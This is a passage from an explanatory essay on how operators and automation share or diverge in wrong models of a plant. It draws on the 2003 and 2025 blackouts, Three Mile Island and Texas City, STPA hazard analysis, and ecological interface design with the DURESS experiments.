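The shared sensor also makes the operator and the automation much worse at catching each other's errors. With it, the automation is wrong in about 42% of the cases in which the operator is wrong, compared with 5% when their errors are independent.

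Better training or better software would do little to reduce the chance that the operator and the automation are both wrong. Halving the errors each makes independently reduces that chance only from 2.1% to 2.0%, while halving the time during which the sensor misleads both reduces it to 1.1%. These percentages are illustrative, and a real plant will seldom have enough failures to measure how often both are wrong at once. But in this example, a second, independent measurement would help far more than improving either the operator or the automation separately.

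A shared belief can have the same effect as a shared sensor. At Moerdijk, operators warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene. According to Leveson, everyone believed that it could not react with the catalyst, so a runaway reaction seemed impossible. Tests had originally shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. The operators and designers also assumed that the nitrogen flow wasn't critical, so the work instructions left it out. The operators thought alarms and pressure fluctuations were normal during start-up. More sensors might have revealed the hotspots in the reactor, but people who considered a reaction impossible could still have misinterpreted the readings.

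The operator and the automation can also be wrong in different ways. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels didn't register its weight. The software therefore treated the aircraft as airborne and kept the thrust reversers from deploying. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forwards until it hit an embankment. Comparing the two models could have exposed the problem, because the software's model represented the aircraft as airborne and the pilots knew it was on the ground. The comparison would not have revealed an error that both models shared.

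### Tracing an unsafe action to a wrong model

Leveson's general account of accidents describes human and automatic controllers in the same terms. Each has a process model, which is its description of the plant's current state. For a person, this is part of the mental model. The controller uses the process model to choose actions and updates it with feedback from the plant. An accident can happen when the model doesn't match the plant. The model may have been wrong from the start because of poor training or a software flaw, or the feedback may be false, missing or late.

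A wrong model is only one possible cause of an accident. A controller may have a correct model and still choose badly, or a valve may fail to carry out the right command. An accident can also happen without any component failing. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software, working as specified, interpreted a false sensor signal as contact with the ground and shut down the descent engines 40 m above the surface. Leveson therefore treats accidents as failures to control a system, whether or not a component fails.

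System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on this account. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. For the vessel, a loss might be an injury from spilled liquid, and the hazard might be a level above 10 m. Analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who or what can act on the plant and what feedback each controller receives. The vessel's operator and level controller can both move the outlet valve, and both rely on the same gauge.

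Next, the analysts look for control actions that would be unsafe in some conditions. It can be unsafe for a controller to take an action, fail to take it, take it at the wrong time or continue it for too long. Closing the outlet is normally harmless, but it is unsafe when the level is high and liquid is still entering.

Finally, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to find out how it could happen. The level controller might close the outlet because a false gauge reading makes its process model show the level falling, and the operator might close it for the same reason. Since both errors could come from the same gauge, the analysts could require a second gauge of a different type, or an alarm that compares the level with the two flows.

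The best evidence that STPA finds problems other methods miss comes from a fertiliser plant. Kamran Jamal and colleagues compared it with HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, in which a team considers what would happen if flows, temperatures and other conditions deviated from the design. According to Leveson's summary, experienced HAZOP analysts recommended 436 actions before the plant started up, but missed the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when one of the plant's units tripped. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire later found the problem, using less than half the people and time.

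This striking result comes from a single plant, and Leveson developed the method. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that STPA had found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison. By 2026 Leveson wrote more cautiously that there had been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP and that many published ones had weaknesses. STPA also depends on what its analysts believe. A team at Moerdijk that accepted the old catalyst tests could have drawn a perfect control structure and still missed the reaction. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a design and checking whether they remain true, which at Moerdijk would have meant watching for changes in the catalyst.

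### The North American blackout of 2003

The 2003 blackout began in Ohio and spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, but the rest of its monitoring system generally kept collecting accurate data and sending them to neighbouring companies. The operators didn't know the alarms had stopped, so they took the silence to mean nothing important had changed. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

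FirstEnergy's operators received evidence against their picture of the grid. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), phoned to ask about a line between the two companies that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy had no alarm for this and dismissed the report. AEP phoned again at 15:19, and one of its technicians verified the trip at the substation. A minute later, AEP's staff decided to treat the evidence from their own fault recorder as a fluke. The disagreement between the companies was effectively a large residual, and both resolved it by doubting the equipment that was right.

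Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's major transmission lines touched overgrown trees and tripped. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44% of its rating. The ratings were also a model of how much power a line could carry without overheating or sagging too far, based on the assumption that the space below it was clear.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was supposed to monitor the region's grid. Its state estimator produced a large error at about 12:15 because its network model showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected this, but forgot to turn the estimator's automatic runs back on and went to lunch. When staff restored them at about 14:40, the estimator failed again because its model did not reflect the loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio.

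At 15:09 an engineer correctly identified this line as the likely problem, but a MISO operator said that it was in service. The engineer spent the next 20 minutes trying to make the estimator work with the line in service, until the operator phoned another grid company and learned that the line had tripped. For those 20 minutes, the operator's belief and the network model contained the same error. The estimator's failure to find a solution was good evidence of an error, but didn't show what to correct. MISO's estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread uncontrollably.

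Automatic protection made a different error. A relay on the Sammis–Star line in Ohio compared voltage with current to detect short circuits, which make the voltage fall and the current rise. By 16:05, other line failures had overloaded Sammis–Star. In the Task Force's simulation, its current was 120% of the rated value and the voltage at one end was 90.8% of normal, so the ratio of voltage to current was 0.908 ÷ 1.2, or about 76% of its value at normal voltage and rated current. The relay treated this low ratio as a short circuit and disconnected the line. Similar relays then disconnected many other overloaded lines, which made the blackout spread faster and further. The relays' measurements could be accurate, but the rule for interpreting them didn't distinguish an overload from a short circuit.

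The companies disagreed on how much power the Sammis–Star line could carry. FirstEnergy used an emergency limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes, the unit for a line's total load, while MISO and two neighbours used 1,076. A load of 1,200 would have been 92% of FirstEnergy's limit but 112% of the limit the others used. The investigators could not establish when or why the limits had changed.

The blackout is therefore a strong case of wrong models, but only partly a case of shared error. FirstEnergy's operators lacked alarms and MISO's estimator lacked the status of a line, and these faults had separate technical causes. But both organisations could lose an important monitoring tool without their staff noticing. An STPA analyst could have traced FirstEnergy's failure to act back to the missing alarms, then asked how an operator would know that the alarm system had stopped. FirstEnergy's system could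 have included an alarm for its own failure, but it did not.

Wrong models were only part of the cause, and the Task Force also blamed poor tree-trimming and FirstEnergy's inadequate study of its own network. It calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. But it warned that by 15:46 even a large cut might have come too late. FirstEnergy's operators had recognised the emergency only about a minute before that, so a correct picture would have had to reach them sooner to be useful.

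### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because the voltage rose too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the European association of grid operators, describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe. Earlier that day, power had begun to oscillate across the grid. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range, so the operators' response was not obviously a mistake.

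The trouble began at about 12:32, when large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the full report. The plants operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the useful power they produced. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power per unit of useful power. A cut of 500 megawatts would remove about 100 megavars of absorption (a megavar is the reactive equivalent of a megawatt) and push the voltage up. The plants did not respond to the voltage because their control rule didn't include it.

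Overvoltage protection then began disconnecting generators. Each disconnection removed more reactive absorption, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Some had protection settings below the required limits and disconnected too early. The rules left others almost no margin, because Spain allowed the voltage on the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times but required some generators to stay connected only up to that same voltage. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe.

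The automatic emergency plans worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall. The plans responded by disconnecting customers, which does not correct an overvoltage and can make it worse by reducing the load on the lines.

Some people on the Spanish side did have a false model, but it was a planning assumption rather than a misreading in the control room. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, said it had planned on the assumption that every generator would meet its legal duty to control voltage. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators, but the expert panel also found that several large conventional ones had fallen short of the requirements. The panel criticized the rules too, because they did not specify how quickly these generators had to respond and set no financial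 penalty for falling short. pv magazine reports a further finding, that operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators were supplying. Operators also could not see most small rooftop solar systems, many of which appear to have disconnected as the voltage rose.

The panel's main explanation for the blackout was ineffective voltage control. Some commentators blamed a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. But the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids in step with the rest of Europe.

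The Iberian blackout therefore fits Leveson's broader account of inadequate control better than it fits the idea that operators and automation shared an incorrect model of the grid. That account still needs qualifying, because some equipment worked as designed while other equipment did not perform as required. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the panel's conclusions, lists many interacting factors, including the oscillations, differences in voltage regulation and the rapid loss of generation, but does not list mistaken reasoning by control-room operators.

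An STPA analyst could still identify connecting the shunt reactors too late as an unsafe action. The reactors absorb reactive power, and Spanish operators switched them by hand. The operators had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Even an operator who understood the danger perfectly then would have had little more than a minute to connect the rest.

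## How poor displays cause knowledge-based mistakes

Spain's grid operators had little more than a minute to stop the 2025 blackout. Operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 and BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 had hours, but they spent much of that time following a wrong plan. In both control rooms, instruments gave a false or incomplete picture of the plant, and later readings seemed to confirm what the operators already believed.

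### How the mistake develops

In James Reason's account, people faced with a problem first try to recognise it, because recognition is faster than reasoning. They start to reason from a mental model only when the familiar rules have failed, and by then they are often short of time. People reasoning this way can keep only a few facts in mind at once, and they give too much weight to whatever is conspicuous or easy to recall. Once they have found an explanation, they look for evidence that supports it, and they may become fixated, holding on to it despite contrary evidence.

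A display can correct such an error by showing the one variable that contradicts it. If the display omits or misstates that variable, the error can reinforce itself. Suppose the operator of our vessel sees the false gauge falling, decides there is a leak and closes the outlet. The real level is rising, but no instrument shows it. The gauge keeps falling, so the operator concludes that the leak is getting worse.

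Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, call such behaviour locally rational. People use what they know to pursue their goals, based on how they see the situation, but they pick up only some of the data, have limited knowledge and recall only some of it at the time. Failing to recall something is easy to confuse with not knowing it. An operator may know that a vessel fills when more goes in than comes out, but not think of it while dealing with a pressure alarm.

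Real accidents rarely fit neatly into Reason's category of knowledge-based mistakes. At both Three Mile Island and Texas City, operators first applied a familiar rule to a situation it didn't suit. Their mistakes became knowledge-based when they had to explain readings that the rule had not led them to expect.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

Water under high pressure cooled the reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the cooling circuit, held water with steam above it. Compressing or expanding the steam changed the pressure in the whole circuit. A relief valve at the top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

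Just after 04:00 on 28 March, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor's coolant could no longer get rid of its heat, so its pressure rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. About 13 seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, and its light on the control panel went out. The operators concluded that the valve was shut, but it had stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light going out showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators could correctly infer that the valve was supposed to be closed, but they still needed to check its actual position.

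About two minutes in, the falling pressure automatically started emergency pumps, which injected roughly 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The operators used this level to judge how much water the whole circuit contained, because no instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel. They had also learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since the circuit would then lose its steam cushion. At about four and a half minutes, they stopped one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

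The operators had the readings they needed to reject this plan. Overfilling the circuit would have compressed the steam cushion and raised the pressure, but the pressure was falling while the level rose. That combination pointed to an opening at the top of the pressurizer, with steam escaping and water moving up to replace it, so the correct response was to keep the emergency pumps running. Soon afterwards, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed still more water into the pressurizer. The level reading was accurate for the pressurizer, but it no longer showed how much water was around the reactor core.

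The operators had probably never seen pressure and pressurizer level diverge in training. Devanney writes in *A Little Background* that the designers of their simulator had programmed the two always to move together. The simulator also stopped if the pressurizer filled, so trainees learned to fear a full pressurizer but couldn't learn what a leak at the top of it would look like.

Other evidence of the open valve had innocent explanations. An emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the discharge pipe as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C). But a small leak had kept the pipe hot for some time before the accident. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, later testified that he also expected the pipe to cool slowly after the valve had opened. This explanation was reasonable in the first few minutes but became weaker as time passed,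 because the pipe should have cooled steadily if the valve had closed.

At 04:11 an alarm reported high water in the reactor building's sump. A few minutes later, a safety disc burst on the tank that collected the valve's discharge. Together with the hot pipe, these signs should have led the operators to suspect the relief valve. But the tank's instruments were on a panel behind the main console, and one more alarm meant little because, according to a shift supervisor, at least 52 were always lit in the control room. The operators closed a second valve in the same line at 06:22, more than two hours after the leak began. One of them testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it.

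The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It also found the operators' training deficient, so the valve light is only part of the explanation.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a 52 m tall distillation tower. According to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, the tower's level instrument covered only a 1.5 m span within the bottom 2.7 m. Operators were supposed to be able to check its reading against a sight glass, but the glass had been too dirty to read for years.

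During the night, a first crew filled the tower until the instrument read 99%, or about 2.7 m, when the real level was 4 m. One high-level alarm sounded at 03:09 and stayed on. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at 2.4 m but never did, and nobody noticed.

The day operator restarted the feed at 09:51 with the tower's outlet valve shut, believing the instructions were not to send the heavy product to storage. The night crew had filled the tower, pipes and heat exchangers, but the operator understood from their brief log entry that they had filled only the tower. The instrument now read 97%, and the reading began to fall slowly, as the operator expected while the tower warmed up.

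The level instrument worked by buoyancy. Once liquid completely covered its sensing element, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth. Heating made the liquid less dense, so the displayed level fell while the tower filled.

The operator could have found the error from the flows. The feed was about 20,000 barrels a day, or 132 cubic metres an hour, and the tower's cross-section was 11.4 square metres. With nothing leaving, the level should have risen by

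132 ÷ 11.4 = 11.6 m an hour.

The last column below applies this rate from 09:51, starting at 4 m, and allows for the liquid that left after 12:59.

| Time | Level displayed | Actual level found by investigators | Level estimated from the flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:51 | 97% (2.7 m) | About 4 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% (2.6 m) | 20 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% (2.6 m) | 30 m | 27 m |
| 12:42 | 80% (2.4 m) | 43 m | 37 m |
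| 13:04 | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m | 40 m |

The later estimates are too low, mainly because the liquid expanded as it warmed, but they are close enough to show that the displayed level was badly wrong. A flow meter added some confusion by showing about 4,100 barrels a day leaving through the closed outlet valve. Even if that reading had been true, the liquid in the tower would have risen more than 9 m an hour and crossed the level instrument's whole span in ten minutes. Long before 11:16, the correct inference was that the level reading was wrong or the liquid was going somewhere unknown, and either was a reason to stop the feed.

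The control system showed the feed on one screen and the product leaving on another, and it did not calculate the difference. The CSB concluded that this made it harder for the operator to recognise the imbalance. The operator reported knowing that the outlet valve was shut, so the problem with the separate screens was that they made it easier not to connect the lack of outflow with the feed rate.

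At 12:41 the pressure in the tower reached 33 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric. The crew thought the bottom of the tower was too hot, which had caused high pressure in earlier start-ups. This was plausible, because they had been heating it by about 41°C an hour and the procedure allowed only 28°C. They opened a vent and the pressure fell, which fitted their explanation. But the actual cause was rising liquid compressing the nitrogen left in the tower. Releasing gas would lower the pressure in either case, so the crew could not tell from the drop which explanation was right.

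The operator had also become concerned that no heavy product was leaving, and began opening the outlet valve at 12:42. Liquid started to flow out at 12:59 and matched the feed by 13:02. This was the right action, but it came too late, and the hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The tower's contents expanded and began to boil, so the level kept rising even though the amount of material inside was falling.

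At 13:14 liquid spilled from the top of the tower into the vapour pipe. The pressure jumped to 63 psi and the relief valves opened, sending liquid to a drum with a tall open stack. The operator noted that the drum's high-level alarm had not sounded, and the crew again blamed trapped gas or a lack of liquid returning to the top of the tower. They reduced the heat, but nobody stopped the feed. Flammable liquid poured from the stack, and the vapour exploded at 13:20. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured.

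The crew twice treated silent alarms as evidence. Earlier, the operator had taken the silence of the tower's second alarm as confirmation that the level had dropped. But that alarm was set at the equivalent of 78% on the level instrument, which had read higher than that all morning. An operator who knew the setting could have seen that the alarm must have failed, but neither the procedure nor the training materials gave the setting. The day before, a supervisor had stopped technicians from finishing their checks of critical alarms because there was no time. If an alarm has an even chance of being broken, its silence should only halve the odds that the level is high.

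### Mistakes about what the automation is doing

In a mode error, the operator understands the plant but is wrong about what the automation is doing. The same button or number can have different effects in different modes, so the right action in one mode can be wrong in another. In 2003, the MISO analyst who left the state estimator's automatic runs switched off created the conditions for a mode error, because anyone who assumed the estimator was running would have trusted an old result.

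An Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots could set the autopilot to descend at a certain angle or at a certain vertical speed, using the same knob for both modes. The display showed "−3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "−33" for 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at roughly 3,300 feet a minute, about four times the rate the pilots needed, until it hit a mountain. French investigators could not prove that the pilots had confused the modes, but considered it one of the most plausible explanations. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed in four digits.

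To avoid this error, the pilots needed to notice which mode was active or see that the aircraft was descending much too fast. Better knowledge of aerodynamics would not have prevented it.

### Errors in digital nuclear control rooms

Modern nuclear control rooms have replaced many fixed dials and paper procedures with screens. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, tried to measure what happens when the screens and the procedures don't match. They analysed 59 officially reported events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025. Two analysts recorded from the reports whether each event involved an interface problem, and whether it involved a faulty procedure or a departure from one.

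One operator took the "O" beside a valve to mean closed, when it meant open. In another event, the procedure used an outdated name for a piece of equipment, and the operator had to search among cabinets that looked alike. A third operator, new to the post, pressed the wrong one of several closely spaced buttons.

The analysts found interface problems in 22 of the 59 events, or 37%. (The 42.6% in the paper's abstract is for the less serious class of events alone.) Procedural problems occurred in 19 of those 22 events, or 86%, compared with 27 of the other 37, or 73%. The abstract describes this as more than doubling the likelihood of a procedural deviation, but it is the odds that more than double:

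(19 ÷ 3) ÷ (27 ÷ 10) = 2.35.

The likelihood itself rises by less than a fifth. This difference is statistically weak, because chance alone would produce one at least as large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24). The study also cannot show how often a poor interface leads to error, because its data exclude all the times operators used the same screens without a reportable event.

All five events with a mismatch between the procedure and the equipment or interface also involved a procedural problem. But the analysts counted outdated or ambiguous instructions as procedural problems, so some of these events would have met both definitions automatically.

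Xiao and colleagues also ran a simulator test in which six graduate students checked readings on screens with deliberate traps, such as nearly identical names and related values scattered across several windows. The students made 22 errors in 518 checks, or 4.2%. The researchers attributed six errors to confusing names and codes, seven to layout and five to labelling, and left four unclassified. They called confusion over meaning the dominant factor, although they attributed slightly more errors to layout. The students did not repeat the checks without the traps, so it is unclear how many of the errors the traps caused.

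The results provide a useful list of faults to look for and are consistent with the view that mismatched screens and procedures cause errors, but they don't establish the size of the effect. Chen and colleagues, who also studied event reports from Chinese nuclear stations, identified training and stress as the main drivers of poor awareness. Both findings can be true because the two groups asked different questions, but the contrast shows how much a result can depend on what the analysts chose to count.

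### Whether "poor display" is a judgement made in hindsight

After an accident, investigators can easily name the reading that would have prevented it. Woods and Cook describe experiments in which people who knew how an event had turned out thought the outcome had been more predictable than people who did not know, even after a warning about this bias. In another study, anaesthetists judged identical care more harshly when told that the patient had come to harm. Critics usually raise this bias in defence of operators, but it also affects how people judge designers. An investigator who calls a display poor because it lacked a certain number may be making the same mistake as one who calls an operator careless for missing a reading.

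Xiao and colleagues' study is open to this objection. Its analysts knew how each event had ended, and they checked their classification of interface faults partly against the remedy the plant later chose. If a plant responded to an error by fitting a barrier over a button, the analysts counted that as support for calling the layout a cause.

In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. The Davis-Besse operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and avoided serious damage. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, then warned colleagues that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake, but no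 new instructions reached Three Mile Island in time. Two separate crews misinterpreted the same pattern of readings, which is hard to explain by one crew's carelessness.

In 1994, an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, also followed a failure to show operators the whole process. According to the CSB, Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommended in 1997 that control systems include an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a summary of what enters and leaves it. The criticism of the Texas City screens was therefore based on advice given eight years before the accident.

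Earlier evidence can show that a display was likely to mislead someone, but other causes may have been at work on the day. To separate them, an investigator needs to ask what each one predicts:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | What investigators found at Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Trained, rested crews make the error with the original display and avoid it with a corrected one | A false level, a failed alarm and flows on separate screens |
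| Training | Crews err even with accurate readings in front of them, and improve after instruction | No instruction in calculating a balance of flows, or in the dangers of overfilling |
| Fatigue | The same crews err more after long runs of shifts than after rest | The day operator had worked 29 consecutive 12-hour days on five to six hours' sleep a night |
| Procedure | Crews who follow it still get into trouble, or find that they cannot follow it | The procedure did not cover a start-up that stopped overnight, or the large swings in level that were common |

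All four probably contributed at Texas City. The evidence on fatigue is the least specific. The CSB estimated that the day operator had lost 1.5 hours' sleep a night, or 43.5 hours in total, and noted that the crew kept responding to the pressure without asking what caused it. Tired people tend to fixate like this, but so do rested people who have a convincing explanation. The lack of training is better established, because the operator knew the outlet was shut and still didn't work out what that meant for the level.

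BP put more weight on the crew's departure from procedure. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that the company's final investigation treated it as a critical factor in the explosion. There is a good argument for this view, because if the crew had followed the procedure, the automation would probably have taken the right action despite the false reading. The procedure called for putting the outlet valve under automatic control with a target of 50%. The reading never fell below 78% during the start-up, so the controller would have kept opening the valve.

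But crews often departed from the procedure. In 15 of the 19 start-ups in the five years up to and including the accident, the level had risen above the instrument's range. Operators often used manual control because the level swung widely, and losing the level altogether could damage the furnace. The tower's high-level alarm was on for more than 50 hours, and its low-level alarm for about five. Managers had the computer records of all this and still certified the procedure every year as up to date. An investigator who concluded only that the crew broke the rules would have missed why nearly every crew did so.

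Replaying the accident on a simulator could help show how much the display mattered. Investigators would give some crews the original screens, others the same screens with a calculated balance of flows, and a third group an accurate level reading. None of the crews should know about the accident. If most crews with the original screens kept feeding the tower and most with the balance stopped, the separate flow displays would be a major cause. If crews with the balance also kept feeding it, the investigators would have to look harder at training. Fitts and Jones did comparable research on aircraft, published in 1947, which traced pilots' misreadings to particular features of instruments and controls. The Texas City investigation made no such comparison, so although it found strong evidence that the displays misled the operator, it couldn't determine whether better screens alone would have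 prevented the explosion.

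## Designing displays that show how the plant behaves

At Texas City, the feed and the outflow appeared on separate screens, and the operator had to work out the difference. Control rooms have traditionally given each sensor its own dial or number and left out anything that no sensor measures directly. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) illustrates the problem by imagining someone who has to tie their shoes using robot arms and typed commands. Fifteen meters give the position of each lace, each arm and the shoe, but the person would struggle to see from them that a lace had broken.

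In ecological interface design, designers first analyse the plant and then draw its governing relations on the screen. The name comes from ecological psychology, which studies how people perceive and act in their surroundings. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, explain why they start with the plant rather than a list of accidents. After Three Mile Island, designers typically chose a set of possible events and worked out what operators would need to diagnose each one, but this method can't cover an event nobody has thought of.

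In a working plant, certain relations hold between the variables, and a fault breaks at least one of them. To notice the break, an operator needs to see every variable in that relation. Nobody knows in advance which relation will fail, so the display should show all the relations that matter to the plant's goals. Engineers use the same principle when they calculate residuals, but with a display the operator, rather than a program, makes the diagnosis.

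### From purpose to parts

Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy describes the same plant at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Process plants usually need five:

| Level | What it describes | In the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Supplying the next stage without overflowing or running empty |
| Abstract function | Flows and stores of mass and energy | Inflow minus outflow equals the change in contents |
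| Generalized function | The basic jobs | Filling, storing and draining |
| Physical function | Components, settings and connections | The valves, the pipes and the gauge |
| Physical form | Location and appearance | Where each valve is and what it looks like |

Moving up a level explains why a function is there, and moving down explains how the plant performs it. This makes faults easier to find. Someone repairing a television can first establish that the power supply has failed, then examine only its components. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies in which researchers could match the reasoning of professional troubleshooters and nuclear operators to these levels. Such matches make the hierarchy a plausible account of how people solve problems, although a scheme this flexible might fit many kinds of reasoning.

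The hierarchy describes the plant itself, not what operators believe about it. A display based on operators' beliefs would reproduce their mistakes, just as Laritz's diagnostic programs could reproduce the gaps in their authors' experience.

Vicente and Rasmussen give one design principle for each of Rasmussen's levels of behaviour. To support skill, operators should be able to act directly on the display, for example by dragging a marker to move a valve. To support rules, each visual cue should always correspond to the same relation in the plant. The pressurizer level at Three Mile Island violated this principle because it stopped indicating the amount of coolant once the water boiled. To support reasoning, the display should show the whole hierarchy, so that operators don't have to remember how everything connects.

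Their case for pictures rests partly on an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. Judgements by eye were rarely exact but always close. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but the standard deviation of their answers was over ten times as large as for judgements by eye. This is a good reason to give operators a picture as well as the numbers, since they can spot a large mistake in a calculation by glancing at the picture.

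### Redesigning the vessel's display

In the vessel with the false gauge, 30 cubic metres enter each hour and 20 leave, but the original display shows only a slowly falling level.

The new display would show the mass balance as a funnel, as Vicente and Rasmussen did for their simulated plant. A bar at the top is as wide as the inflow, a bar at the bottom is as wide as the outflow, and a line joins their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical. When more liquid enters than leaves, the line leans outwards towards the top, and the more it leans, the faster the level is rising. Here the lean shows the level rising 2 m an hour.

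Suppose the gauge failed half an hour ago, just after someone had confirmed a level of 4 m. It now reads 3.95 m. The display calculates a second level from the flows alone:

4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 m.

The display shows the predicted level beside the gauge reading. Errors in the flow meters could add 0.4 m of error to the prediction for each hour since the last confirmed level, so the display shades the range from 4.8 to 5.2 m. The gauge reading is far below this range, and the operator can see the conflict without doing any arithmetic.

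The display should also show the size of the discrepancy, which is 10.5 cubic metres an hour. It should label this "unexplained flow", not "leak", because a false gauge would produce the same number. A forecast can then show what each possible action would do under both explanations:

| Action | If the gauge is false | If the vessel is leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both flows alone | Overflows in 2.5 hours | Empties in about 40 hours |
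| Cut the inflow to 25 | Overflows in 5 hours | Empties in 3.6 hours |
| Cut the inflow to 20 | Level stays at 5 m | Empties in 1.9 hours |
| Shut the outlet and leave it shut | Overflows in 50 minutes | Overflows in about 1.6 hours |

Shutting the outlet, which looked sensible on the original display, leads to an overflow under either explanation. A small cut in the inflow gives the operator at least 3.6 hours to find out what is wrong, compared with 2.5 hours if they do nothing. The operator can see that the small cut is a good first move without knowing which explanation is right, though a leak of a dangerous liquid would still be an emergency.

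The predicted level becomes less useful as meter errors accumulate. After three hours it could be off by 1.2 m, so someone needs to check the real level from time to time with a sight glass or an independent gauge. The display must not use the suspect gauge to correct its prediction, because that would hide the disagreement between the two.

### Experiments on DURESS

Vicente and Rasmussen developed their ideas using DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation). Two streams of water can each supply either of two heated tanks. The operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one tank at 40°C and the other at 20°C, while meeting a changing demand for water from each. Adding water to a tank also cools it, and diverting a stream to one tank can leave the other short of water. The tanks respond slowly, and heating an empty one damages it.

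One display showed only physical information, meaning the component settings and the variables the operator was trying to control. The other added functional information, such as the flow in each pipe and the mass and energy balances. It showed both balances as funnels and connected them to the temperature, which depends on the energy in the tank divided by its volume. A diagonal line represented this relation, and its slope changed with the volume.

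An operator could use the second display to trace a fault. If a tank's temperature changed unexpectedly and the diagonal moved, the cause was in the mass balance. If the diagonal stayed still, the cause was in the energy balance, and the operator could check whether the energy going in or coming out had changed. The display also separated the heater's energy from the energy in the incoming water. A blocked valve would stand out because it would be set to open but have no flow through it.

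The first experiment was part of a doctoral thesis by Vicente (1991), *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*. Novices and experts in the theory of heat and fluid flow watched recordings of DURESS with each display. In some recordings the plant worked normally, in others it had a single fault, and in others its variables changed in ways that broke the laws of physics. After 25 to 30 seconds, participants diagnosed what was happening and recalled the final value of each variable. They had only one session to get used to each display, no training in diagnosis and no feedback, because Vicente wanted to study reasoning in unfamiliar situations.

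The functional display improved diagnosis, mainly among the experts. Participants who remembered the functional variables more accurately also made better diagnoses, but memory for the physical variables was not significantly related to diagnosis. The functional display also improved memory for the functional variables when the plant behaved normally or had a fault. Recall was worse when the plant broke the laws of physics, although the display looked the same. Vicente and Rasmussen therefore argue that the display helped because it showed how the plant behaved, not just because it looked better.

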